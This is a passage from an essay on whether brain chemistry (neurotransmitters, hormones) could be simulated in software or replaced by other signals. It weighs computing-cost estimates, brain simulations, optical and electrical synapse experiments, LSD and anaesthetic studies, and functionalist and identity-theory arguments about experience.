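Any error in solving the receptor equation shrinks as b settles towards 0.5, but in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. Many models of neural circuits are chaotic, and parts of the brain may be too. If errors doubled every 10 milliseconds, a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place would grow as large as the signal in about half a second.

A simple example is to take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and keep repeating this. Two starting values that differ by one part in a million lead to completely different sequences after about 20 steps. But from almost any starting value, the long-run average is 0.5, and a third of the numbers are below 0.25. So a simulation can be wrong about every number after the first few dozen and still have the right statistics. Climate models use the same idea to estimate how many storms a typical winter will have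 without predicting the weather on a particular day.

This doesn't always work. For example, the rule "double x and drop the whole-number part" is also chaotic, but an ordinary computer running it gets stuck at zero, because each step discards one of the finite number of binary digits that store x. Adding a tiny random number at each step prevents this. Brain chemistry has random variation, so a realistic simulation would normally include some anyway.

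Because of chaos, no simulation could predict exactly what a particular person will think next Tuesday, even from a very good scan of their brain. This matters much less for P5, since the brain itself would also take a different course if a few of its molecules had moved differently. The simulation needs to follow a course the brain could have taken, with about the same probability that the brain would have taken it.

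### How expensive would it be?

A computation can be possible in principle but require far more computing power than anyone could obtain. In 2002, Thagard discussed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Kurzweil had multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. Thagard thought that this left out most of the brain's chemistry and suggested 10²³ instead.

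His figure depends on some large assumptions. He counts every protein molecule in the brain as a small processor, and he supposes that a neuron that releases hormones, or causes a gland to release them, can influence a million others. He says he doesn't know how to estimate that last number. He also multiplies a billion proteins per cell by 100 billion neurons and gets 10¹⁷ instead of 10²⁰. Using the correct product, multiplying by a million gives 10²⁶, a thousand times his published figure.

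In 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier became the first to pass 10¹⁸ calculations a second on a standard test. It used about 20 megawatts, while a human brain uses about 17 watts. At Frontier's efficiency, 10²³ calculations a second would take about 2 terawatts, more than half of the world's average electricity use. The corrected figure of 10²⁶ would take hundreds of times the world's average electricity use, or about 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

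The amount of computation a simulation would need depends mainly on its level of detail, so these figures don't measure it. A simulation could need less, because many proteins hold the cell together or do routine maintenance, and a program can often track a protein's concentration instead of every molecule. But simulating how each protein folds and moves would take far more than one calculation per molecule per second.

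Suppose a program divided a 1.2-litre brain into cubes 1 micrometre wide and updated the concentrations of 100 signalling chemicals in each cube every millisecond. It would make about 10²⁰ updates a second, or about 10¹⁷ if the cubes were 10 micrometres wide. The coarser grid would need something like a single large supercomputer, while the finer grid would need hundreds. These estimates leave out the reactions the chemicals set off inside cells. How fine the grid must be depends on how local chemical signals are, and researchers still disagree about that for dopamine.

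### Is software inherently wasteful?

Thagard returned to the subject in 2022 with an argument about energy. Processing information takes energy, and the amount depends on the material that does the processing. He concluded that information processing depends on the material too. If so, minds are not independent of what they are made from.

This argument has a gap, because two machines can use different amounts of energy to do the same computation, just as a petrol car and an electric car use different amounts to drive the same route. Energy does limit how fast a machine can run, and an animal that was too slow to notice a hawk would not survive. But if a program simulated both the animal and the hawk at the same reduced speed, the simulated animal would have as much time to escape as a real one.

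The argument does better as a claim about what is practical. Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, develops this version. She calls a system practically medium independent if there is a formal description of it that meets two conditions:

1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything the system is known to do.

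She uses "feasibly" to mean with the resources humans could reasonably expect to have, leaving aside unrealistic new technology. Most existing computers pass this test. She thinks the brain fails it because the descriptions humans could implement with those resources leave out too much, and one that included all the relevant molecules would require too many resources.

Her main reason for expecting this is efficiency. A person could send signals with one arm. If the arm can only be up or down, each position carries 1 bit, but if an observer can distinguish 16 angles, each carries 4 bits. The second code conveys more information with the same arm, but it is harder to transfer to something else because it depends on how arms move. In an earlier blog post, Chirimuuta compares two ways of sending messages with a flock of sheep. One uses electric fences to keep the sheep on fixed paths, and would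 work just as well with goats. The other lets the sheep roam while the people reading the code gradually adapt to how the sheep move. This saves the cost of the fences and conveys more information, but replacing the sheep with goats would change the messages.

Engineers spend resources on keeping heat and other disturbances from changing the 0s and 1s in digital computers, which is one reason computers have fans. Since this protection takes energy, Chirimuuta expects evolution to have used whatever physical properties of cells were helpful, without separating the ones that process information from the rest. A digital simulation would have to represent all these properties explicitly, which would take a lot of resources.

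This is a good reason to expect a lot of biological detail to matter, but a weaker reason to think that nearly all of it does. A code that uses every small difference is very sensitive to noise, and brains have to cope with plenty of noise. A fever that raises body temperature by 2°C speeds up many of the body's chemical reactions by roughly 15% to 25%, yet someone with a mild fever can still talk, remember and recognise their family. Chirimuuta herself cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She acknowledges that neuroscientists haven't settled how much detail a model can leave out.

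She also doesn't calculate how much computing power and energy a sufficiently detailed simulation would need, and suggests this as a task for future work. The calculation matters because "infeasible" covers very different situations. A simulation that needed a computer the size of a planet and all the sun's energy for a billion years would be physically impossible for practical purposes. One that needed a thousand of today's supercomputers would be expensive now but might be affordable in a few decades. P5 is the claim that software can do the brain's processing, whether or not anyone can afford to run it. Large resource requirements make it less likely that such software will ever exist, but they refute P5 only if no physically possible computer could meet them.

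### What brain simulations include

Existing simulations of whole brains leave out most of the chemistry. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Philip Shiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of an adult fruit fly's central brain with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections, based on a wiring diagram made from electron microscope images. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. If no more inputs arrive, the total gradually decays. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection.

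When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. It also identified neurons involved in cleaning the antennae. That a model with such simple neurons could do this suggests that some fast behaviour depends mostly on wiring.

The model represents chemistry mainly by whether each neuron excites or inhibits the cells it connects to, which the researchers decided using predictions of its neurotransmitter. The model has no neuropeptides spreading between cells and no hormones. A hungry fly responds more strongly to sugar than a well-fed one, partly because of neuromodulators, but the model has nothing that corresponds to hunger. The worm experiments, in which a model based on wiring predicted responses poorly, suggest that omissions like these can matter even over a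 few seconds.

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the fly's visual system using its wiring but not measurements of how strongly each type of cell responds. They set those values by training the model to detect motion. The trained model predicted many features of real neurons' activity. Such training can partly make up for missing chemistry. If a modulator usually makes a type of cell more sensitive, the trained value may include that effect, but it won't show how the cell changes when the modulator's level changes.

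Simulations of mammal brains are larger but have similar gaps. In 2025 a team of Japanese and American researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's whole cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The simulation has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and its neurons are more realistic than those in the fly model. But most of the cells that supply the cortex with noradrenaline, serotonin and dopamine are in deeper parts of the brain, so a model of the cortex alone doesn't include them.

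Chirimuuta makes a similar complaint about artificial neural networks in general. She says they at best roughly track the brain's electrical signals, don't represent the chemical processes that change synapses, and learn at very different rates from animals. Simulations of the chemistry do exist, she says, but they take too much computing power to scale up even to a circuit for one mental task.

On a small scale, simulating the chemistry has worked well for decades. Thagard mentions a 1999 study by Upinder Bhalla and Ravi Iyengar, who modelled the chemical pathways inside cells on a computer. In their simulations, connected pathways combined signals over different timescales and formed self-sustaining feedback loops. None of these processes proved unsuitable for software.

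The computation required is one obstacle to doing the same for a whole brain, and missing data is another. A wiring diagram shows where the synapses are, but not which receptors each cell has, how much of a peptide it releases or how far the peptide travels. Without this information, a modeller can't write an accurate program, however fast the computer is. The omissions in today's models are therefore weak evidence against P5. The models' successes aren't strong evidence for it either, because predicting which neurons make a fly feed is much easier than reproducing everything the fly's brain chemistry does.

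Hormones add a further difficulty because many come from outside the brain. To simulate how a frightened person's adrenaline rises and falls, a program would need a model of the adrenal glands, the heart and the blood, or at least a stand-in that supplied the right levels at the right times. The levels would take little computation to simulate, since a hormone that is well mixed in the blood can be represented by little more than one number. Working out how each type of cell responds to the hormone would be much harder, especially when the response includes switching genes on and building new receptors over several days.

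## Whether a neurotransmitter can be replaced by something else

P4 requires only that something could do the brain's processing without neurotransmitters and hormones. That something need not be software, as it must be for P5. Biologists have tested small parts of this idea by giving neurons in worms and mice new ways to signal to each other, including light. They measured neural activity and behaviour, so their results are evidence about P4 but not about P3, the premise about experience.

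Some philosophers think that replacing neurotransmitters might change the brain's computation if the brain computes with them, rather than only using them to deliver results.

### Are transmitters vehicles of computation?

Spikes are the usual candidates for the brain's vehicles, the signals that its computations operate on. Piccinini and Bahar argued in 2013 that the features of spike trains that matter, such as their rate and timing, are similar throughout the nervous system, whether the stimulus is a sight, a sound or a touch. A silicon circuit could produce these features too. They concluded that spike trains are medium-independent, meaning that the rules for processing them depend only on differences among them, not on what they are made of.

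*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters*, a conference abstract from June 2026, objects that spikes may not be the only vehicles. Nobody has shown that neurotransmitters can't be vehicles too. If some of them are, according to the abstract, one of three things follows:

1. Some of the brain's cognitive operations are not computations, so the computational theory of mind covers less of the mind than its supporters think.
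2. The brain doesn't literally carry out the kind of computation that existing mathematical theories describe, which suggests that it isn't a computing system.
3. Some neural computations depend on their medium, so medium independence may not be a useful idea in computational neuroscience.

According to the abstract, the paper presents evidence that certain transmitters are vehicles, at least in part. Such evidence is needed because a lack of proof that they aren't vehicles is no reason to think they are.

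The three outcomes also depend on the assumption that transmitters would be medium-dependent vehicles, which Piccinini and Bahar reject. *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (Maley, 2023) quotes a passage in which they count neurotransmitters and hormones among the vehicles that neurons manipulate, and say that "analogous considerations apply" to them. If they are right, transmitters can be vehicles without any of the three outcomes following. So the disagreement is about whether the rule a synapse follows mentions a particular substance, as in "if glutamate binds, become more likely to fire", or only a signal, as in "if the signal from that cell is strong enough, become more likely to fire".

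Maley doesn't think Piccinini and Bahar have shown that even spikes are medium-independent. Sights and sounds produce similar spikes, but that similarity concerns what causes the spikes, whereas medium independence concerns which properties of the spikes the processing is sensitive to. If silicon could produce the same spikes, they would be multiply realizable, but that wouldn't make them medium-independent, since corkscrews are also multiply realizable and Piccinini himself classes them as medium-dependent.

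A simpler defence is that the standard equations for a neuron's firing describe it as a response to voltage and leave out properties such as colour. By Piccinini's definition, that is enough for medium independence. Maley replies that the same reasoning would make a door lock a computer, because a lock responds only to the heights of the cuts in a key, whatever the key is made of. Piccinini could avoid this by requiring someone to define the rule abstractly in advance, as the designers of digital computers do. But then no natural systems, including brains, would qualify, because nobody defined their rules in advance. Maley avoids both problems by requiring computation to involve representation.

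Receptors are somewhat like locks. The NMDA receptor is named after NMDA, a molecule that chemists first made in a laboratory and that opens the receptor by fitting where glutamate does. However, the same key can be cut from brass or steel, while glutamate's shape depends on its particular atoms, and few other molecules fit the same receptors. The rule for an existing synapse may therefore be hard to separate from its chemistry, which gives the 2026 abstract some support.

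P4 could still be true. Transmitters could be medium-dependent and still be replaceable by something that produces the same result in the next cell. Similarly, people can remove a cork from a bottle with a screw, two thin prongs or compressed air, although all of these tools have to act on a cork. Even if a synapse without glutamate is doing different processing by definition, that is no reason to expect the animal to behave differently.

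### Light in place of glutamate

The worm *C. elegans* backs away when something touches its nose. A sensory neuron called ASH detects the touch and releases glutamate, which excites other neurons, including AVA and AIB, and the worm reverses. Researchers at ICFO, a photonics institute near Barcelona, disabled this link and built a new one that used light. They called their system PhAST, for "photons as synaptic transmitters". They first described it in *Deploying photons for communication within neuronal networks* (Porta-de-la-Riva, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) and published the journal version in 2023.

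To disable the link, the team edited a gene so that ASH could no longer package glutamate in its vesicles. They then gave ASH a luciferase, an enzyme that produces light by oxidizing a smaller molecule called a luciferin. This one came originally from a deep-sea shrimp, and other researchers had altered it to work only when there is plenty of calcium, as there is in an active neuron. AVA and AIB received a channelrhodopsin, an ion channel that opens in response to light. The new sequence was:

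1. A touch on the nose activates ASH, and calcium flows in.
2. The calcium switches on the luciferase, which emits blue light.
3. The light opens the channels in AVA and AIB, and positive ions flow in.
4. AVA and AIB become active, and the worm backs away.

In the classic test of this reflex, a worm crawls into an eyebrow hair that a researcher places in front of it. The team also built a device, the Trap'N'Slap, that holds a worm in a narrow channel and pushes a rubber membrane against its nose while they record calcium in the receiving neurons. The light restored both the avoidance response and the activity of the receiving neurons. The team's paper, *Using photons as neurotransmitters in C. elegans*, reports that the light-sensitive channel needed as few as 10,000 photons to produce a behavioural response.

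The system could also create signals that weren't there before. Male worms normally respond less to a touch on the nose than hermaphrodites do, and PhAST raised their response almost to the hermaphrodites' level. The team also paired a green luciferase with an inhibitory channel to suppress a pain response, and rewired an attraction circuit to produce avoidance, according to a later review by some of its members, *Bioluminescence as a functional tool for visualizing and controlling neuronal activity* (Porta-de-la-Riva, Morales-Curiel and colleagues, 2024).

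Of the experiments discussed here, this is the most complete replacement in a living animal, because the glutamate signal from ASH was missing and light took its place. But backing away is close to a yes-or-no response, so a crude signal may be enough to trigger it. The result doesn't show that AVA and AIB received all the information that glutamate would have carried.

Replacing glutamate with light also removed only some of the chemistry. Light crossed the gap, but the worm needed luciferin to produce that light, and the team had trouble getting luciferin through the worm's thick outer layer. The channelrhodopsin detects light with retinal, a small molecule related to vitamin A. Every other neuron that used glutamate still had it.

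### Optical synapses between mammalian neurons

*Selective control of synaptically-connected circuit elements by all-optical synapses* (Prakash, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar link built between mammalian neurons. The luciferase is always active but travels in the sending neuron's vesicles, so it enters the synaptic gap when the neuron fires, much as a transmitter does. If the experimenters have added luciferin, the luciferase produces light in the gap, which opens channels in the receiving neuron.

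They first grew neurons on grids of electrodes, with the luciferase in some cells and light-sensitive channels in others. Adding luciferin increased firing at 62 electrodes when the channels let in positive ions, and reduced it at 49 electrodes when they let in negative ions. The same liquid without luciferin had no consistent effect. The signal's effect depended on the channels in the receiving cell, as a natural transmitter's effect depends on the cell's receptors.

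These neurons were also releasing their ordinary transmitters, so the team needed to show that light could work alone. They added drugs that block the receptors for glutamate, GABA and glycine, which silenced the whole culture for several minutes. The table shows the results of adding luciferin as well.

| Treatment, with receptors blocked | Electrodes | Did the receiving neurons fire more? |
|---|---|---|
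| Luciferin with the drugs or immediately after them | 37 | Yes |
| Liquid without luciferin | 38 | No |
| Luciferin about 20 seconds after the drugs | 18 | No |
| Electrical stimulation of the sending neurons | 35 | No |
| Electrical stimulation, then luciferin immediately | 10 | Yes |

The 20-second result probably occurred because silent neurons stop releasing luciferase and the enzyme already in the gap drifts away. Electrical stimulation made the neurons release more of the enzyme, so luciferin worked again.

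Other tests ruled out most alternatives. Luciferin had no effect after the team cut the fibres between the sending and receiving neurons, although a lamp could still make the receiving neurons fire. It also had no effect after treatment with botulinum toxin, which cuts the SNARE proteins that vesicles need to release their contents, or in cells with mutant light-sensitive channels that could not carry current. The signal therefore very likely travelled by light.

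The optical synapse's timing was much less precise than glutamate's. Glutamate clears from a synaptic gap within milliseconds, whereas luciferase remained for at least a short time after the culture fell silent, and the excitatory channel stayed open after the light had gone. Luciferases emit little light, so engineers choose channels that stay open for a long time and let in more current for each photon they absorb. Porta-de-la-Riva and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how quickly either system can switch on and off. An optical synapse of this kind can signal that a cell has been active, but probably can't transmit a rapid pattern of spikes. If the timing of spikes matters, as Piccinini and Bahar allow, it would lose some of what a natural synapse transmits.

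Prakash and colleagues then tested the system in living mice. They put the luciferase in neurons of the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, and put the light-sensitive channels in inhibitory neurons in the part of the cortex that handles touch. These inhibitory neurons help produce gamma oscillations, rhythmic activity at about 30 to 100 cycles a second. Three mice had both parts of the system, and three control mice had only the luciferase.

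Luciferin produced light in both groups. Over the next 20 minutes, gamma power rose by an average of 1.16 decibels (about 30%) in the mice with the channels and by 0.03 decibels (less than 1%) in the controls. The mice with the channels also had more bursts of gamma activity, with an average of 327 compared with 199 in the controls.

All three mice with the channels scored higher than all three controls on both measures. With groups this small, chance would produce that separation on a given measure one time in 20. The paper reports much stronger statistics for its 75 electrode contacts per group, but contacts in the same brain aren't independent. The culture experiments are stronger evidence that the system works.

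The mouse experiment didn't replace a neurotransmitter either, because the thalamic neurons still released glutamate and the light added to its effect. The team didn't test whether the mice behaved differently.

### A connection with the wrong effect

Electrical synapses might seem an easier substitute. Rabinowitch, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2014), in *Rewiring neural circuits by the insertion of ectopic electrical synapses*, point out that a chemical synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein, while an electrical one can be made of a single kind. They put one such protein, mouse connexin 36, into chosen neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm builds its own electrical synapses from an unrelated family of proteins, so the mouse protein should pair only with itself, and a new connection should form only where two neighbouring neurons both make it.

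One pair of neurons was AWC, which detects odours, and AIY, which helps control the worm's movements. AWC becomes less active when the worm smells benzaldehyde, an odour that attracts it. Since AWC normally inhibits AIY through a chemical synapse, AIY then becomes more active. In normal worms, calcium fell in AWC and rose in AIY in response to the odour. In worms with the mouse protein in both neurons, calcium fell in both, because the electrical synapse passed on AWC's change in voltage without reversing it and overrode the inhibitory signal.

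The team tested behaviour by placing 20 worms on a plate with benzaldehyde at one end and plain solvent at the other. The next day they calculated an index:

index = (worms near odour − worms near solvent) / (worms near odour + worms near solvent)

If 15 worms went to the odour and 5 to the solvent, the index would be 0.5. If the worms had no preference, it would be about 0. The worms with the new connection lost their attraction to benzaldehyde.

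Worms can still find odours after researchers have destroyed AIY, so a misleading signal from AIY seems to have done more harm than no signal. But the reversed signal to AIY may not account for the whole loss, because worms with the mouse protein only in AWC also had some trouble finding the odour. In those worms, the protein may have joined the left and right AWC neurons, which aren't normally connected in this way.

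The researchers also connected two neurons that detect salt. One normally responds when the concentration rises and the other when it falls. Once connected, both became active in either case, so their activity no longer showed whether the concentration was rising or falling. The worms became worse at navigating by salt.

The odour experiment left the original chemical synapse in place, so it didn't cleanly replace chemistry with electricity. It shows that a substitute must have the right effects, and that a simple electrical connection can't do what an inhibitory synapse does. This doesn't count against P4. The same technique can help experimenters elsewhere. *Astrocytic connexins in alcohol use disorder*, a later review, reports that connexin 36 and engineered relatives can change neural activity and behaviour in mice as well as in worms.

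### Replacing a molecule and replacing its effects

Glutamate has different effects in different places. Glutamate from ASH excites AVA, but AWC uses it to inhibit AIY, which has a different receptor. A replacement for glutamate throughout the worm would have to do both. In mammals, glutamate has further effects, and optical synapses have reproduced only some of them.

| What glutamate does | Have optical synapses done this? |
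|---|---|
| Excites the next cell | Yes, with less precise timing |
| Inhibits cells that have a suitable receptor | Yes, with a different light-sensitive channel |
| Helps NMDA receptors detect coincidences and strengthen synapses | No |
| Causes slower changes through G proteins | Not in these experiments |
| Gives neighbouring cells material to recycle | No |

Some of the gaps look easier to fill than others. The light receptors in animals' eyes already work through G proteins, and Prakash and colleagues suggest that an optical synapse could use receptors of this type. Learning would be harder to reproduce, because an ordinary channelrhodopsin opens whenever enough light reaches it, whether or not the cell is already active. An engineer would need to add something like the NMDA receptor's magnesium plug and a way for the channel's opening to strengthen the connection. Recycling matters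 only if the brain still uses glutamate, so a complete replacement might not need it.

Another approach is to replace both a signaling molecule and its receptor. *A genetically encoded tool for reconstituting synthetic modulatory neurotransmission* describes HySyn, which creates slow, modulatory links between chosen neurons. As Prakash and colleagues explain, it uses a neuropeptide from *Hydra* and a matching channel that lets calcium into the receiving cell. They also describe a system based on allatostatin, an insect peptide that has no effect on mammals unless experimenters supply its receptor, which then allows it to inhibit the cell. These systems add new links rather than replace existing modulators, but they show that a nervous system can use a foreign molecule as a signal.

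Hormone treatment shows that having the right molecule isn't enough either. People whose adrenal glands have failed can take cortisol as tablets, under the name hydrocortisone. The tablets replace the molecule but not the system that controls how much is released. Healthy glands release more cortisol during a serious illness, so patients have to take extra or risk a life-threatening crisis. Some patients instead take prednisolone, a different molecule that acts on the same receptor. It has most of the same effects but causes less salt retention. Many patients need a second drug to retain salt anyway, because their glands no longer make the hormone mainly responsible for it.

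In all these cases, nearly all of the body's other chemistry was still working. The worm that responded to light still used ordinary transmitters to move its muscles, and its neurons still relied on their usual chemistry to stay alive and fire. The experiments are therefore good evidence that particular signals can be replaced, but they provide little evidence about whether all of them could be replaced at once, or whether whole neurons could be.

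Substitutes that work separately could also interfere with each other. In PhAST, the luciferase spreads through the whole sending neuron, so its light might open channels in neighbouring cells other than its target. Different colours could keep a few signals apart, but luciferases emit only between about 450 and 700 nanometres, and each light-sensitive channel responds to a broad range of colours. The human brain has more than 100 neuropeptides, many of which can pass through the same fluid and still affect different cells.

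## Whether experience depends on particular chemicals

P3 is the premise that experience depends only on what processing goes on, not on how it is carried out. Drug studies in people test this more directly than the experiments with artificial synapses in worms and mice, because people, unlike those animals, can report whether anything felt different. A researcher can change one part of a volunteer's brain chemistry for a few hours and ask what it was like.

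### Blocking the effects of LSD

LSD acts on several kinds of serotonin and dopamine receptor. In *The fabric of meaning and subjective effects in LSD-induced states*, Preller, Herdener and colleagues (2017) tested whether the serotonin 2A receptor was responsible for the drug's effects on experience. On different days, 22 healthy volunteers took a placebo, LSD alone, or LSD after ketanserin, which occupies this receptor without activating it. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which treatment was given on which day. After LSD alone, music that had meant nothing to the volunteers began to seem personally important. Taking ketanserin first prevented both this and the drug's general effects on experience.

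*Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states* describes a second study from the same laboratory, which tested 100 micrograms of LSD in 24 people. A questionnaire asked about experiences such as leaving one's body or seeing images in response to sounds. Ketanserin again blocked the effects completely. Brain scans showed that LSD strengthened the links between sensory and movement regions and the rest of the brain, and weakened the links of regions that combine information from many sources, and that ketanserin prevented both changes. The pattern of LSD's effects across the cortex also matched a map of where the gene for the 2A receptor is most active.

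In another trial, *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD*, volunteers took ketanserin an hour after the LSD. The experience peaked at about the usual strength, but its average length fell from 8.5 hours to 3.5. LSD stays in the blood much longer than 3.5 hours, so its presence in the body isn't enough to produce the experience.

"Blocked completely" means that the volunteers' ratings didn't differ detectably from their ratings after a placebo, and a small effect could go undetected in groups of this size. Ketanserin also binds to some receptors for histamine and adrenaline. But the match with the gene map is hard to explain unless the effects that ketanserin blocked depend mainly on the 2A receptor.

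The brain doesn't make LSD, but LSD changes experience by activating a receptor for the neurotransmitter serotonin. Mescaline has a very different structure from LSD, yet it produces similar experiences and seems to do so largely through the same receptor. Lisuride, a medicine for Parkinson's disease, is much closer to LSD in structure but doesn't normally cause hallucinations. So a molecule's effect on the cell is a better guide to how it will change experience than its structure is.

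That supports the view that serotonin matters because of what it does. It doesn't show that the 2A receptor is replaceable, because LSD and mescaline both act on the brain's own 2A receptors. The receptor also isn't what makes a person conscious, since people who took ketanserin, which blocked many of their 2A receptors, were still awake and had roughly normal experiences.

### Anaesthetics and the gut

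Doctors can make people unconscious with substances that have almost nothing in common chemically.

| Anaesthetic | What it is | Main known action |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol | An oily organic liquid | Strengthens the inhibitory effect of GABA |
| Sevoflurane | A gas containing fluorine | Strengthens the effect of GABA, among other actions |
| Ketamine | An organic molecule containing chlorine | Blocks NMDA receptors |
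| Xenon | Single atoms of an almost inert gas | Blocks NMDA receptors |

Xenon is the most striking example because it forms no ordinary chemical bonds in the body. Its atoms interfere with the receptor by lodging in it. If these drugs have a common effect that explains the loss of consciousness, it is presumably a change in how large networks of neurons behave, since the drugs share neither a structure nor a receptor. (They may not remove experience in every case. Ketamine often causes vivid dreams, and doctors usually judge that someone is unconscious from a lack of response and, later, a lack of memories.)

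Anaesthetics show that various chemical changes can interrupt whatever consciousness requires, but not that various chemicals could supply it. The LSD studies are more useful here because they involve a foreign molecule that changes experience in a specific way instead of shutting it down.

The gut contains roughly 90% of the body's serotonin, where it helps control the muscles that push food along. As far as anyone knows, this serotonin produces no experience by itself. It can make a person feel sick, but it does so through the nervous system. Some cancer drugs cause gut cells to release serotonin, which activates the endings of the vagus nerve, and the nerve then signals the brain. Doctors prevent the nausea with drugs that block serotonin receptors on those nerve endings and elsewhere.

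So as far as anyone knows, serotonin isn't enough for experience without the right circuit. That qualification matters because a gut with experiences of its own would have no way to report them. Block said on Mindscape that an isolated part of the cortex could conceivably have experiences completely cut off from reasoning and report. Most people would find this less plausible for the intestines, but the absence of reports can't be the reason.

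### What drugs cannot separate

Serotonin changes experience by changing how circuits handle signals, which is a form of information processing. This doesn't show that information processing is all serotonin contributes to experience, because something that contributes in one way may also contribute in others. Blood, for example, takes part in the brain's information processing by carrying hormones to it, but it also delivers oxygen, without which people quickly faint.

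Neurotransmitters do things besides signalling, such as providing neighbouring cells with material to recycle, but that doesn't show that those things affect experience.

To test whether experience depends on particular chemicals, a researcher would have to separate a chemical's physical effects from its computational effects. When LSD activates a receptor, the physical effects are that proteins change shape, ions move and the neuron becomes easier to excite. The computational effect is that the neuron responds differently to its inputs. Every drug that alters experience has both kinds of effect at once. If a researcher could change the physical process in a person's brain while leaving the computation exactly as it was, she would describe her experience exactly as before, because her reports are among the computation's outputs. Her reports therefore couldn't reveal a change in her experience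 even if there was one.

Functionalists disagree about which effects matter for experience. Schwitzgebel, in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, distinguishes computational functionalism from a weaker view, bare functionalism. A bare functionalist can describe causes and effects in physical terms. If part of an oven's role is to cook a turkey, a computer model of an oven doesn't fill that role, however accurate its calculations are. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of functionalism, each of which treats a different level of organization as the one that matters for consciousness.

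Dennett's claim that chemicals matter only because of their functional roles therefore gives P3 less support than it seems to. If the roles are computational, the claim amounts to P3. If they include physical effects, such as changing the electrical field around a cell, someone could accept the claim and still deny that a different mechanism carrying out the same computation would have the same experience.

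What a system does depends on its physical make-up, and nervous systems do a lot that a computational description leaves out. This makes biological naturalism look less mysterious. As Godfrey-Smith (2026) understands it, the view does not claim that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in experience just because they are made of different materials. He suggests that the make-up of nervous systems may matter a great deal to feeling while making only fine-grained differences to intelligence.

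### Is a feeling a type of brain state?

The philosophical view that ties experience most closely to the brain is the identity theory, which U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended in the 1950s. It holds that a type of feeling simply is a type of brain state, in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. The traditional example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres. (This was always a stand-in for whatever neuroscience would discover. C-fibres are actually nerve fibres that carry signals from the body to the spinal cord.)

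The identity theory neatly explains why drugs affect feelings, since changing the brain state is changing the feeling. It would also make P3 false if those brain states were partly chemical. If fear is a state that includes the release of noradrenaline, nothing without noradrenaline feels fear, whatever processing it does.

In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised an objection that persuaded many people to abandon the theory that mental states are physical and chemical states of the brain. If pain is a particular brain state, every creature that can feel pain must be capable of that state, but mammals, reptiles and molluscs have very different brains. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that some mental state, such as hunger, occurs in both people and octopuses but goes with different physical states in each. One such case would refute the theory. He proposed instead that mental states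 are functional states of the whole organism, which different mechanisms can realize.

The philosopher Paul Schweizer points out that an electronic circuit and a person working with pencil and paper can implement the same Turing machine. If experience, like computation, can be implemented in different physical systems, there is no reason to expect it to depend on a particular chemical such as serotonin.

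Some identity theorists reply that mental kinds may be narrower than Putnam assumed. Human hunger and octopus hunger might be different states that share a name, just as "jade" turned out to cover two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim used that comparison in 1992 to argue that a mental state with very different physical realizations might not be a single scientific kind. In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale made the related point that Putnam described hunger coarsely enough for people and octopuses to share it, but described brains so finely that no two species could match. The hungers would also differ if described as finely as the brains, and the brains might be the same if described as coarsely as hunger.

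Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, draw the same lesson from corkscrews. People can make a corkscrew in many ways, but in far fewer if it must be a moulded plastic corkscrew of a particular shape. They also describe a distinction the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro made in 2000. A waiter's corkscrew and one with two handles are multiple realizations of the same kind of tool because they work differently, whereas two corkscrews that differ only in the colour of their plastic are not. By this standard, a molecule that opened the same channels as glutamate, in the same way, might be more like a change of colour than a new realization.

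Dividing pain into narrower kinds, such as human pain and octopus pain, doesn't explain what the experiences have in common. If a person and an octopus both hurt when cut, identifying each pain with a different brain state leaves open why both of them hurt. An identity theorist can answer that the two pains may feel quite different, or that the brains share some property nobody has identified yet. Neither answer is absurd, but both depend on discoveries that haven't been made. About a third of the philosophers who answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted functionalism about consciousness, according to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* from Meditations on Digital Minds. Identity theorists were a smaller minority.

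Octopuses are also a much better test of whether experience depends on brain anatomy than of whether it depends on brain chemistry. They last shared an ancestor with humans more than 500 million years ago, and their brains look nothing like ours, but their neurons use serotonin, dopamine, glutamate and acetylcholine, as ours do. In 2018 Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave a few octopuses MDMA (ecstasy), which causes human neurons to release serotonin. The octopuses, which are normally solitary, spent more time near another octopus.

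In a paper collected in *Comparative animal consciousness* (Irwin, Chittka and colleagues, 2023), Jon Mallatt and Todd Feinberg argue that consciousness evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (such as octopuses). That would be good evidence that different kinds of brain can support experience. But all three groups inherited the same basic set of neurotransmitters, so this wouldn't show that experience is possible without those chemicals.

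### Block's meat hypothesis

Block's paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (online 2025, print 2026) is the most direct recent challenge to P3. The word "meat" comes from a comic short story in which machines are disgusted to discover that creatures made of meat can think. Block begins by distinguishing roles from realizers. Being fragile, or breaking easily when struck, is a role. Its realizer is whatever makes the object fragile, which in glass is the lack of a regular crystal structure and in cast iron is a network of tiny cracks.

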